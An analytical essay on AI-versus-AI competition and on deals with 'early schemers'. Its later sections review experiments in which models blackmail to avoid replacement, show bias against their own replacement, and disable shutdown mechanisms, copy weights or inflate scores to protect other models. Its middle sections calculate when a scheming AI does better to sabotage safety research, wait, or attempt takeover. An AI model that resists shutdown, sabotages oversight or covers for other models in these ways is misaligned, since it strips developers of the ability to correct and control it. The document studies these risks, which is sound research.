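If A and B neither fight nor merge, they may go on competing for a long time. Suppose A was deployed early and controls 99 per cent of the world's compute and money, B controls the rest, and neither can remove the other. A might be able to keep its share indefinitely by doing whatever B does, but on a larger scale.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examines this idea for people competing with AI systems that don't share their goals. He measures success by flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose use the holder can decide later, such as money or a data centre that can run any program. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain such influence over the distant future, an equally large group of people could use a comparable one and gain about as much. "Stealing"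 a strategy here means copying it. Under this assumption, if people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

The same reasoning applies to A and B only if they, and not their developers, control the resources.

### How copying protects a share

Christiano's argument builds on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, she considers games in which players divide a fixed total. The games are symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions but not on who the player is.

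Suppose there are 100 players, each with one unit of resources. A directs 99 of them and B directs one. A works out how B chooses its action, including the odds if B chooses at random, and has each of its 99 players choose independently in the same way. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects a hundredth of the total and A expects 99 per cent. For example, if all 100 bid for a contract that only one can win, A has a 99 per cent chance of winning it.

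A needs to know how B chooses its move, but not which move it chooses. A's players also don't have to coordinate any better than B's. Taylor points this out because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

Smaller majorities have less protection. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, then everyone in the larger group pays a dollar and the smaller group splits the money. If two players work together and pick different colours, the other three lose money overall whatever they pick. If all three pick blue, they pay three dollars. If two pick blue and one picks red, they pay two dollars and get back $1.50. Two of the three can copy their opponents' choices, but the third is left without an opponent to match. A doesn't have this problem because its 99 players divide evenly into groups of B's size.

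A bare majority can also end up with far more than its initial share. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the majority's number divide the total. A coalition of 51 players can choose one number at random and all pick it. Each of the other 49 has a 1 per cent chance of matching it, so the coalition expects at least 99 per cent of the total.

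Taylor's theorem assumes that anyone can copy an action exactly, but she notes that real actions depend on circumstances such as location. If B earns money by repairing machines in nearby factories, A may have to copy B's way of finding customers rather than the repairs, and it is not obvious how A could work that out from B's behaviour.

Copying also takes time. Suppose B finds a way to double its resources every month, and A needs three months to copy it. If A's resources stay the same during those months, B's grow eightfold, and B's share rises from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. A's share then stops shrinking unless B finds another method or A can't use the one it has copied.

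The cryptographer Wei Dai commented that strategy-stealing looked more like a goal than an assumption. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal of making it true could use a better name.

### Goals that are harder to serve

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them depend on what the competitors want. A can check a proof by computer in seconds, so it can train other systems to write proofs and reject any that fail, whereas B may have to wait decades to learn whether a treatment lengthens lives. B also has to keep people alive throughout the competition, and people are easier to harm than backup copies of software.

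These differences matter less while both systems are only gathering resources. B can train other systems to earn money, which is easy to count, and decide later how to spend it on health. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano suggests that people could ask an AI to gain flexible influence and leave them in control of it.

Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, such as failing to understand a rival's complicated plan. Christiano answered that the AI's judgement of which resources were useful would reflect everything that unaligned systems knew. Even then, a system that needs its developer's approval for each step could understand B's strategy perfectly and still not get permission to copy it.

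Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The AI would then gain influence without outcompeting anyone.

### A small difference in growth

A keeps its share only if its resources grow about as fast as B's. With continuous compounding, a 99-to-1 advantage disappears after ln(99)/*g* years, where *g* is B's annual growth rate minus A's. If B grows 5 percentage points a year faster, *g* is 0.05 and the shares are equal after about 92 years.

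| B's advantage in annual growth | Years until shares are equal | Years until B has 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 919 |
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 184 |
| 20 percentage points | 23 | 46 |

These periods would be shorter if AI had sped up growth in general. If both systems' growth rates were ten times higher, the 5-point difference between them would become 50 points, and B would catch up in about nine years.

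One system might grow faster because it saves more. Suppose both earn 10 per cent a year on their resources, but the leader spends half of its earnings on its goal while the later system reinvests everything. The leader then grows by 5 per cent a year and the later system by 10. The theorem-proving A could avoid this by putting off most of its proofs, if a theorem proved later is worth as much to it as one proved now. A system that wants people to be healthy can't put off treating patients in the same way, so it would have fallen behind if it had come first and the theorem-proving system second.

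Christiano thinks caring about the present puts an actor at only a one-time disadvantage. The leader could set aside part of its resources for present needs and let the rest grow at the full rate. If it spent half its resources at once and then reinvested all its earnings, its share would fall from 99 to 98 per cent and stay there. Wei Dai called this answer "too glib", because even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what they would value on reflection. The loss would also continue if new needs kept arising, as patients' needs do.

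The leader may also fund things that benefit everyone. If it spends 2 per cent of its resources each year on preventing disasters and B spends nothing, B grows about two percentage points a year faster and catches up after about 230 years. B has little reason to contribute, because it owns only 1 per cent of what the spending protects.

Leaving resources to others can have the same effect. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. The misaligned variant spreads if its expected penalty is smaller than the share the aligned one leaves. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources lost if detected.

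Suppose the aligned variant gives away 10 per cent. If the misaligned variant has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and losing 30 per cent, its expected penalty is 15 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent and stops it from spreading. If the chance of detection were only 20 per cent, the expected penalty would be 6 per cent and the misaligned variant would spread. Mohseni counts customers leaving as a penalty, so not every penalty requires a regulator.

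Detection may weaken as misaligned systems become more common, because some of the monitors may be misaligned too. If monitors come from the same population and the expected penalty starts at 15 per cent, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than a third of the population and take over when they make up more.

A system may also keep its resources but lose the goal it wanted them for. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers systems that compete so fiercely that they rewrite their goals to win favour with others. Suppose two systems divide each day's resources in proportion to how much weight their goals give to winning favour. If both give it half the weight, they get equal shares. If one then gives it full weight, that system gets two-thirds, so the other does the same. Their shares are equal again, but neither has any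 of its original goal left. They could avoid this by agreeing on a maximum weight.

### A game in which the first mover surrenders

A leader may also be unable to copy a rival that is willing to risk destroying everything. Wei Dai illustrates this with a two-player game that at most one player can win.

| Outcome | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 3 | 0 |
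| Second player wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The first player can press a button that ends the game, surrender, or pass. If it presses the button, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both players lose. If it surrenders, its opponent wins. If it passes, the second player gets the same three options with the same odds. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

The first player's best move depends on how the second player would respond to a pass. If the first player passes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the second player, passing is worth 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so it will press. The first player can predict this, so it values passing at only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. It therefore surrenders, and the second player wins without taking any risk.

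The first player has the same button and the same odds as its opponent. It gives up because it would much rather the second player win than have both lose, while the second player doesn't care whether the first player wins or both lose. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply because the players' values add up to 3, 5 or 0, depending on the outcome.

A system that wants people to be healthy could be in the first player's position if it would rather leave the future to a rival than risk a war that killed everyone. A system that cares only about theorems would be more willing to take that risk, unless it expected its rival to prove many theorems too. In the game, the first player would press the button if it valued its opponent's victory at less than 1.8.

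Moving first helps the cautious player, so it isn't the source of that player's disadvantage. Going first lets it surrender before its opponent takes the risk, which gives it 2. If its opponent had the button first, the opponent would press it, and the cautious player could expect only 1.2.

If both systems care mainly about how many resources they eventually control, and those resources are hard to destroy, their competition is closer to dividing a fixed total. Threats matter more if one system can credibly destroy most of the world's hardware or kill people the other wants to protect. Such a threat can change the division even if nobody carries it out.

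### Systems that only want to expand

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go badly. Competitors may waste resources even though they would all prefer not to, or some goals may have an advantage even when nobody wastes anything. Agreements can solve the first problem because everyone gains from them, but they may not solve the second.

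For example, suppose two systems each own half of one galaxy and are racing to settle a second. They can burn resources to expand faster, and each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to how much it burns. If each values what it has left plus what it wins, each does best by burning half of what it owns when the other does the same. Each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy, but they could have had a whole galaxy each by agreeing to burn nothing and split the new one equally.

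Now suppose one of the systems values only the new territory it wins. It burns all its resources in the race, and the other's best response is to burn about 41 per cent of its own. The expanding system ends up with 0.71 of a galaxy and the other with 0.59, although they started out equal. Both could do better by agreeing to skip the race and give the expanding system three-quarters of the second galaxy.

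Carlsmith's hardest case is a system that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, as an end in itself. A system with such goals, which he calls "locust-like", has no reason to accept a deal that prevents waste, because it wants to consume the resources. He admits it is slightly unfair to imagine a rival that wants exactly what everyone else would negotiate to avoid. But he thinks milder versions could arise gradually if systems that come to value power or growth for their own sake do better than others.

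Carlsmith also describes advantages that don't depend on valuing expansion. A system willing to lie and steal may beat one that isn't, and a system that acts without reflecting may beat one that stops to think. These advantages don't always favour worse goals, since a system with bad goals could also have scruples or fragile people to protect.

Carlsmith's remedy is to limit this kind of competition, for example by preventing anyone from creating locust-like systems or by restricting the settlement of space. He also finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to do it could become tyrannical or stop people from learning and experimenting. After the talk, someone proposed banning only the locusts. Carlsmith replied that this would help if few goals were dangerous, but that the other ways of losing would still need attention.

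Secure defence could make such control less necessary. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defending territory in space would be easier than attacking it. By that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The commenter still wanted safeguards until the question was settled. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about how wars in space would go.

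If A can defend its territory using few resources, a rival that expands faster reduces A's share of the total without taking anything A already has. A would still prove as many theorems as before, but it would lose the chance to use the unclaimed territory that the rival takes.

That loss could be enormous. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of unowned resources in the solar system, which could supply a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. If B captured only a millionth of this energy, it would have a thousand times as much as Earth receives from the sun. A's 99 per cent share of Earth's resources would then matter mainly if it had helped A reach the rest first. The essay is about countries and companies, which might use such resources to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without a war. It suggests delaying large-scale extraction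 and settlement to keep options open.

### Making an early division permanent

A could try to make its share permanent through a binding agreement with B before B outgrows it. B would regularly transfer resources to A to restore the original shares, and these transfers would be small if they started early. If B has 1 per cent of all resources and is growing 5 percentage points a year faster than A, it would have to transfer only about 0.05 per cent of all resources after a year. If they waited until the shares were equal, B would have to transfer 49 per cent.

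B has little reason to accept a permanent 1 per cent. Left alone, it would have about 11 per cent after 50 years and half after 92, so it would agree only if it feared something worse or cared little about the distant future. Mohseni argues that people should bind AI to future terms while they can still stop it from becoming more powerful, because later terms will reflect its greater bargaining power. By the same reasoning, A should seek an agreement early and B should delay.

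Any such agreement would also have to last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of the systems that understood its original goals, and consult them when a new situation made the rules unclear. It could also compare the copies to find and correct errors.

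Keeping the copies in separate places would protect them from accidents. If an institution kept copies at ten sites, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its copy before the next repair, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. This protection would be much weaker if the same flaw or attack could affect every site. Exact copying would also preserve any mistake in the original goals.

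Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could resist outside threats if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A's 99 per cent share might be enough to meet that condition. But to hold B at 1 per cent, the institution would have to inspect B's hardware, limit its growth and stop it from secretly claiming new resources. With that much control over both systems, it would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, even though A and B still existed.

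## What can an early system do if it expects to be replaced?

A system that runs on its developer's hardware has no resources of its own to fight over or trade. Suppose a system, A, is the most capable AI in the world in March and secretly cares only about having theorems proved. It knows its developer will replace it with a better model in December, and it is far too weak to take control of the company.

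*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines this position. An early schemer is an AI that conspires against its developer but has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Stastny and colleagues guess that this chance would rise drastically once it could automate all of AI research, because it would be better at planning and people would oversee its work less. In their fictional example, the early model automates software engineering in March 2028. It never tries to take control, but it quietly holds back safety research. Nine months later its developer deploys a model that can automate all AI research, and that model takes over.

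An early system could still influence the future after its replacement, but only if a later system took control and then did something for the early system's goal. The later system might happen to share that goal, might reward the early system for its help, or might have the goal because the early system had helped to shape it. The early system could instead make a deal with people.

### A successor with the same goal

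If A's successor also wanted theorems, A would lose little from being switched off. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls this possibility especially worrying. He imagines a GPT-6 that is confident a later GPT-8 will share its goals, since the two have similar designs and training data. Even without an agreement between them, GPT-6 then has reason to help GPT-8 escape human control. Carlsmith expects the two models' values to be at least much closer to each other than to a given human's. But he adds that training may shape AI motivations so strongly that models differ from one another more than people do.

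Stastny and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the goals would match. If A has a selfish goal, such as high scores for itself, a successor with the same kind of goal would pursue its own scores rather than A's. Different training runs could also produce different goals, since many goals might lead to equally good performance in training. Finally, A may not have worked out what it ultimately wants, so it can't be sure another system would reach the same conclusion.

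One reader objected that A's existence is evidence that the developer's methods are more likely to produce this goal again, since they have already done so once. Another thought the chance of recurrence depended on the goal. A system that wants to gather energy and answer questions correctly could expect ordinary training to produce that goal again, but a system that wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left could not. A's goal is somewhere in between, and a developer that trains heavily on mathematics might produce it repeatedly.

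A successor can also be of little use to A even if its goal is closer to A's than people's goals are. If the successor's goal were to find shorter proofs of known theorems, it would resemble A's goal, but the successor might never prove anything new.

### A reward from the successor

An early system can't rely on a successor with a different goal to reward it for helping the successor gain power. Once in power, the successor would need nothing more from the early system, and the two can't agree on terms beforehand because the successor doesn't exist yet.

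Carlsmith compares the early system's situation to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle in decision theory. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he has no selfish reason to pay. But if the driver is a good judge of character, he gets the lift only if he would pay. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems could cooperate like this, but Carlsmith thinks he assumes too quickly that the relevant systems will be capable of it. The early system, in the driver's position, would have to predict the behaviour of a more capable system before anyone had trained it.

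An earlier proposal, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, adds that people have a reason to become trustworthy that a future AI lacks. If people show that they keep promises to AI systems, systems like A may help them. A successor that takes control years later can't influence A's decision by being generous, because A will already have made it. Stastny and colleagues compare A to someone who betrays a besieged city hoping the conquerors will reward them, a strategy that has had mixed results.

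This argument is weaker for more capable systems that exist at the same time and can negotiate directly. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* accepts that such systems might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

### Shaping the successor

If A helps build its successor, it might try to give the successor A's own goal. Its opportunities to do so would depend on its role, which could range from scoring the successor's answers to running the whole training process.

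A's developer tried and failed to give A the intended goals, and Stastny and colleagues see no clear reason why A would do better with its successor. A would have to work in secret, with fewer chances to find out whether its efforts were succeeding. If A wasn't sure what it wanted, it also wouldn't know which goal to pass on. It could instead try to make the successor loyal to A, but that might be hard to do without anyone noticing.

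The developer's failure doesn't prove that A would fail. The developer may have been in a hurry, or its aims may have been harder to specify than "prove theorems". A might also understand AI training better than its developer did. But a system much better than people at this work would probably be close to automating AI research, and would no longer be an early schemer.

### The price of A's cooperation

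People have an advantage over any successor as partners for A, because they already exist and can talk to it. Stastny and colleagues propose a deal in which A shows that it is misaligned, stops holding back safety research and reports the security flaws it knows about. In return, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent A's interests. The foundation invests most of the money until people have the tools to check whether A kept its side.

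Stastny and colleagues use invented odds to show how much both sides could gain.

| | Humans prevail | Early AI prevails | Later AIs prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Early AI sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

These odds imply a price. Suppose A values resources linearly, so that twice as many are worth twice as much to it, and counts control of everything as 1. Let *x* be the share of a human-controlled future that people promise A, and *q* the probability that later AIs share its goal. Cooperation is worth 0.9*x* + 0.1*q* to A, and sabotage is worth 0.01 + 0.49*q*. A therefore cooperates if

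*x* > (0.01 + 0.39*q*) / 0.9

If later AIs never share A's goal, people can secure A's cooperation by offering it about 1.1 per cent of the future. If there is a 10 per cent chance that later AIs will share its goal, the share needed rises to about 5.4 per cent.

People could give up much more than that and still benefit. If they also value resources linearly, sabotage leaves them with 0.5 on average and a deal leaves them with 0.9(1 − *x*), so they gain from any deal in which *x* is below 44 per cent.

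But A may not believe the promise. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden considers an offer that people have a 50 per cent chance of honouring. He supposes that the AI halves this to 25 per cent because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees. The last column below shows the price if A also thinks it has only a 25 per cent chance of being paid.

| Chance that later AIs share A's goal | Price if A fully trusts the promise | Price at 25 per cent trust |
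|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 22% |
| 25% | 12% | 48% |
| 50% | 23% | 91% |
| 100% | 44% | No offer is enough |

If A has 25 per cent trust that people will keep their promise, and the chance that later AIs share its goal is above about 23 per cent, A will require more than people who intend to keep the promise would be willing to give. If A is certain that later AIs share its goal, neither side gains from a deal even with full trust, because the least A would accept equals the most people would give. Finnveden makes the same point more generally. If all AIs act as one side, all humans act as the other, and both value resources linearly, any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Differences between AI systems' goals make a deal possible.

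The amount people must offer A also depends on what A would get from them without a deal. Suppose a future under later AIs would be worth 10 per cent of the maximum to A because their goals partly overlap with its own. If people would prove enough theorems to make a human-controlled future worth 10 per cent as well, the amount falls from 5.4 per cent back to 1.1 per cent. So A's similarity to its successors raises the amount only if their goals are closer to A's than people's goals are.

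An easily satisfied system needs far less. If a millionth of all resources would give A everything it wants, a promise of that amount is enough even if A is only 25 per cent confident that it will be kept, unless A thinks the chance of a shared goal is above 55 per cent. Finnveden thinks such a system might receive resources even without a formal promise, because at least a few people would probably want to reward it for helping.

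*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* notes that one AI might change the odds only slightly. Suppose sabotage by A would shift one percentage point of probability from humans to later AIs, instead of 40, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the later AIs share A's goal. A would then accept as little as 0.1 per cent of the future in return for not sabotaging, but people would gain from the deal only if they gave A no more than 1.1 per cent.

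### Why a deal could fail

No AI company can promise anyone 1.1 per cent of future resources, the lowest figure in the table. Finnveden considers a pledge of 10 per cent of a company's equity, which would be worth 1 per cent of all resources if the company's owners ended up with a tenth of them. A larger promise would need the support of governments, and later generations would have to honour it.

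Trust may be an even harder problem, because A's developer controls nearly everything A sees. The developer could also negotiate with A, learn its secrets, erase its memory of the conversation and start again. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, says that developers have a strong incentive to trick their systems into revealing misalignment, so the systems will be wary of offers. Safety tests make this worse, because they often place AI systems in invented situations without telling them.

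Finnveden and two researchers at Forethought, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, propose that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark genuine offers with a label they never used falsely, and would compensate systems they had deceived in safety tests. Small immediate payments would also be easier to believe than promises about the distant future. Finnveden suggests that if a favour is small enough, doing it may be easier than faking convincing evidence of it.

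Even an honest deal might leave the AI worse off. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that a system that admitted to being misaligned would give its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. That risk would discourage a system that expected years of useful work, but it matters less to A, which will lose its position in December anyway.

People also have to be able to trust A. They could quickly confirm some kinds of help, such as a demonstration of an ability that A had been hiding, but would find it much harder to tell whether A was doing its best at safety research or had given up hope of taking control. Stastny and colleagues would hold back most of the payment until people had better tools for answering such questions, but this works only if A is willing to wait. A also runs as many copies, and one copy's agreement might not influence what the others do, so Stastny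 and colleagues suggest training the model on documents that describe the deal. Agreement among the copies matters less if people only want evidence of misalignment, because one copy can provide it.

Payment could also reward the wrong behaviour. Transformer gives the example of offering a model $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. The model might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. One reader of Stastny and colleagues' proposal compared the idea to negotiating with terrorists. One of the proposers replied that refusing to pay ransoms works because it discourages people from taking hostages, whereas A is misaligned whether or not anyone offers to pay it, and people are better off if it comes forward.

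The time for making a deal may also be short. For most of its development, an AI system may be so easy to control that people gain little by making a deal with it. If progress is fast, it or its successor could soon become strong enough to prefer taking control to anything people could credibly offer.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether offering Claude 3 Opus a deal would stop it from deceiving them. According to Transformer, they gave the model a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation to causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and they donated $4,000 on its behalf. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objections to Fish. The experiment shows that offers can change a model's behaviour. It is weak evidence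 of what a system like A would accept, since A would be planning for the long term.

Finnveden made a rough estimate of what a very ambitious version of such offers could achieve:

- He gives a 15 per cent chance that the pledge of equity would persuade an AI to cooperate, and halves it because other AIs might have cooperated anyway.
- He estimates that cooperation would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 17 percentage points.
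- He multiplies by 20 per cent for the chance that AI systems are hiding such goals at all, and by 55 per cent because people might discover the problem in another way.

The result is a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points in a risk Finnveden puts at roughly 20 per cent. He would not take these numbers at face value, but thinks they justify more work on the idea.

### Making each generation different

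Developers could lower A's price by making its successors less likely to share its goal. With the odds in the table, each 10-point fall in that chance reduces the price by about 4.3 percentage points if A trusts the promise. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes varying the design of each generation, the order of its training data, or the random numbers that set its starting state. Developers would still try to align every generation with people, but if they failed twice, the two misaligned systems would probably have different goals.

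Nobody knows how well this would work. According to the proposal itself, the task may determine the goal no matter how the training varies. A personal assistant, for example, might always end up wanting to help its user. Varying the training is most useful if a system picks up its goal early in training, more or less by accident, and keeps it. Developers could test this by checking which changes in training alter the values of small models.

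In the discussion under *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter suggested changing every optional choice in the training that gives a model its character, and regenerating all the data for that training. A more expensive option would be to switch to an entirely different approach, perhaps from another company. The commenter warned that even the cheaper option has drawbacks and might increase the overall risk, since developers would have less experience with each new method. They preferred to train separate models only for research, using methods very different from those used for deployed models. The research models could be much smaller than the best models. Researchers could offer them deals as a way to study scheming, or ask them to check the work of deployed systems.

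Variety also makes it more likely that at least one system will accept an offer. In one of Finnveden's examples, three independent systems each have a 20 per cent chance of cooperating, so the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent. If better offers raise each system's chance to 35 per cent, the chance of at least one cooperating rises to 73 per cent. If the three systems always made the same choice, it would be only 35 per cent.

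### Acting early or waiting

A system has less reason to be patient if none of its successors share its goal. Suppose A could openly try to take control, but failure would alert people and prevent any later takeover. In the table, quiet sabotage is worth 0.01 + 0.49*q* to A, where *q* is the chance that later AIs share its goal. If *q* is 10 per cent, sabotage is worth 5.9 per cent of the maximum, so A would not make an open attempt with a 3 per cent chance of success. If *q* is zero, sabotage is worth only 1 per cent, and A would make the attempt.

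Varying the training could therefore provoke the attempt it is meant to discourage. This would most affect systems with between a 1 and a 5.9 per cent chance of success, which are slightly too strong to count as early schemers. A credible offer could remove the danger. If A fully believed a promise of 5 per cent of the future, cooperation would be worth 4.5 per cent to it, which is better than a 3 per cent chance of taking everything. If A thought the promise had only a 25 per cent chance of being kept, cooperation would be worth only 1.1 per cent, and A would still make the attempt.

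People might even prefer an open attempt to secret sabotage, because on these assumptions they would prevail 97 per cent of the time if A made the attempt and 50 per cent of the time if it sabotaged them. But that depends on whether they would recognise a failed attempt for what it was and then stop more dangerous systems. Competitive pressure might lead them to fix the immediate problem and carry on. Even a failed attempt could also do serious harm.

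A's decision also depends on how its chance of success changes over time. Waiting might help A if its developer comes to trust it with more work, but A could lose its goal through retraining or its position to a successor. Suppose its chance of success would rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent over the next month. If the risk of retraining or replacement in that month is 10 per cent, waiting gives A a 2.16 per cent chance, so it should wait. If the risk is 25 per cent, waiting gives it only a 1.8 per cent chance, so it should act now. If the replacement date is fixed, A would be under the most pressure to act just before that date, when it could gain nothing more by waiting.

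A reader of Finnveden's notes suggested that developers could reduce this pressure by promising to keep a copy of every AI and run it occasionally. Another replied that a system can't achieve its goal while it is in storage. A stored copy of A, for example, proves no theorems. But storage could make a promised reward more credible, because people would be able to examine A's conduct later and consult it about how to spend its payment.

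These calculations assume that A estimates its chances correctly and acts on them. An early system might overestimate its strength and act too soon, or never consider taking control even when it could succeed.

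## Do present models resist replacement or pass on their traits?

Researchers have tested whether current models resist replacement and whether they pass their traits to later systems. They usually test for resistance in fictional workplaces and for transfer using harmless traits, such as a fondness for owls.

### Blackmail in fictional companies

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave leading models from several developers jobs in fictional companies. VentureBeat reports that the models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both replacement threats and conflicting goals. According to Fortune (2025), the tests left the models few options, and in an extreme case models allowed fictional deaths.

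These rates come from two pressures at once, so they don't show how much each contributed. The theorem-proving A would resist replacement because replacement would frustrate its goal. But a model might resist without any such goal, perhaps by imitating stories about machines that resist. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to remove one pressure at a time.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reuses the blackmail scenario without giving the model a goal. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs. After further training meant to make it believe statements marked as facts in its prompt, it did so in 33 of 240. The researchers also tested this further-trained version with four different goals. Only the goal that put results ahead of ethics raised the blackmail rate, and only when it appeared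 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task.

In March 2026, however, Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was (reported in Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. The Qwen result shows that this doesn't hold for every model.

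*SchemeArena* (2026) also suggests that goals are the main trigger for scheming. When researchers added an explicit long-term goal, OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Qwen3 schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of tests.

Critics conclude that the scenarios are contrived. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that self-preservation in Anthropic's study depended on a single line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Google DeepMind researchers add that businesses almost never use prompts that stress goals so heavily. Mowshowitz replies that people will routinely give models such instructions.

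Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. Unusual prompts are a serious weakness in a test of how often today's business software will blackmail someone. A test that supplies a strong goal is more relevant to what a system like A would do, since A is assumed to have one, but it can't show that ordinary training would give a system such a goal.

### Judging one's own replacement

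In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models for advice on 1,000 invented decisions about whether to upgrade a piece of AI software. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times. The replacement always scored higher on average, usually by a few percentage points.

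The main measure is how often a model recommends keeping the old system when told it is that system, but recommends the upgrade when told it is the replacement. This rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 78 per cent for a fast version of xAI's Grok 4 and 61 per cent for GPT-5.2, but 20 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 per cent, and would make the opposite reversal, arguing against its own role both times, just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare, so chance explains little of the bias.

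As a control, the models also judged the same cases as an outsider. When the scores were close, the outsider often kept the old system too, since switching has drawbacks. A deployed model's reluctance is reasonable in those cases, and the inconsistency between roles may come from the model overstating the replacement's merits when it plays the replacement. Overall, though, the outsider's verdicts matched those given in the replacement's role much better than those given in the deployed role. In the most biased models, the verdicts given in the deployed role agreed with the outsider's weakly or not at all.

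Adding a sentence to the instructions could change the result considerably. The table gives the rate of self-serving reversals for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Added instruction | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% |
| A competitor will be asked too | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
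| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The reasoning version's score had a standard deviation of about 15 points across repeated runs, so most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The standard version's score varied by only about two points. Its bias fell when the new model was a continuation of the old one. Even a direct instruction to accept replacement didn't remove the bias.

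Migliarini and colleagues also ran trials using real models' names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although both replacements had better scores than it did. If A behaved like this, it would be more willing to give way to its developer's next model than to a rival's system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement at least half the time, including some with lower scores than its own. Its low rate of reversals may therefore reflect deference as much as good judgement.

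In another version, the replacement was as capable as the deployed system and less likely to write malicious or insecure code. Six models still made the self-serving reversal in 31 to 78 per cent of cases.

These experiments test a weaker premise than the one the theory needs. The two systems differ in scores or safety, but the model isn't told that its replacement would pursue a different goal. It also only gives advice, so a biased answer doesn't show that it would act to stop the upgrade.

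Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports a milder interest in successors. The model more often prioritized having a say in matters such as its successor's development. Asking for a say is an open way to seek influence, whereas an early schemer might try to shape its successor in secret.

### Protecting other models

Some models also act to keep other models running. Kahn describes experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which one model had to assess another or manage its files. If the first model did the job faithfully, the second would be shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent this, and the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal.

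All seven models tested sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The protection was weaker, but still present, when the two models had worked together badly.

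The presence of another model also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present and in 1 per cent when none was.

If A or B avoids shutting down other models, it might be less willing to disable a rival. But it might also help a successor evade human control, even if the two had different goals and had made no agreement.

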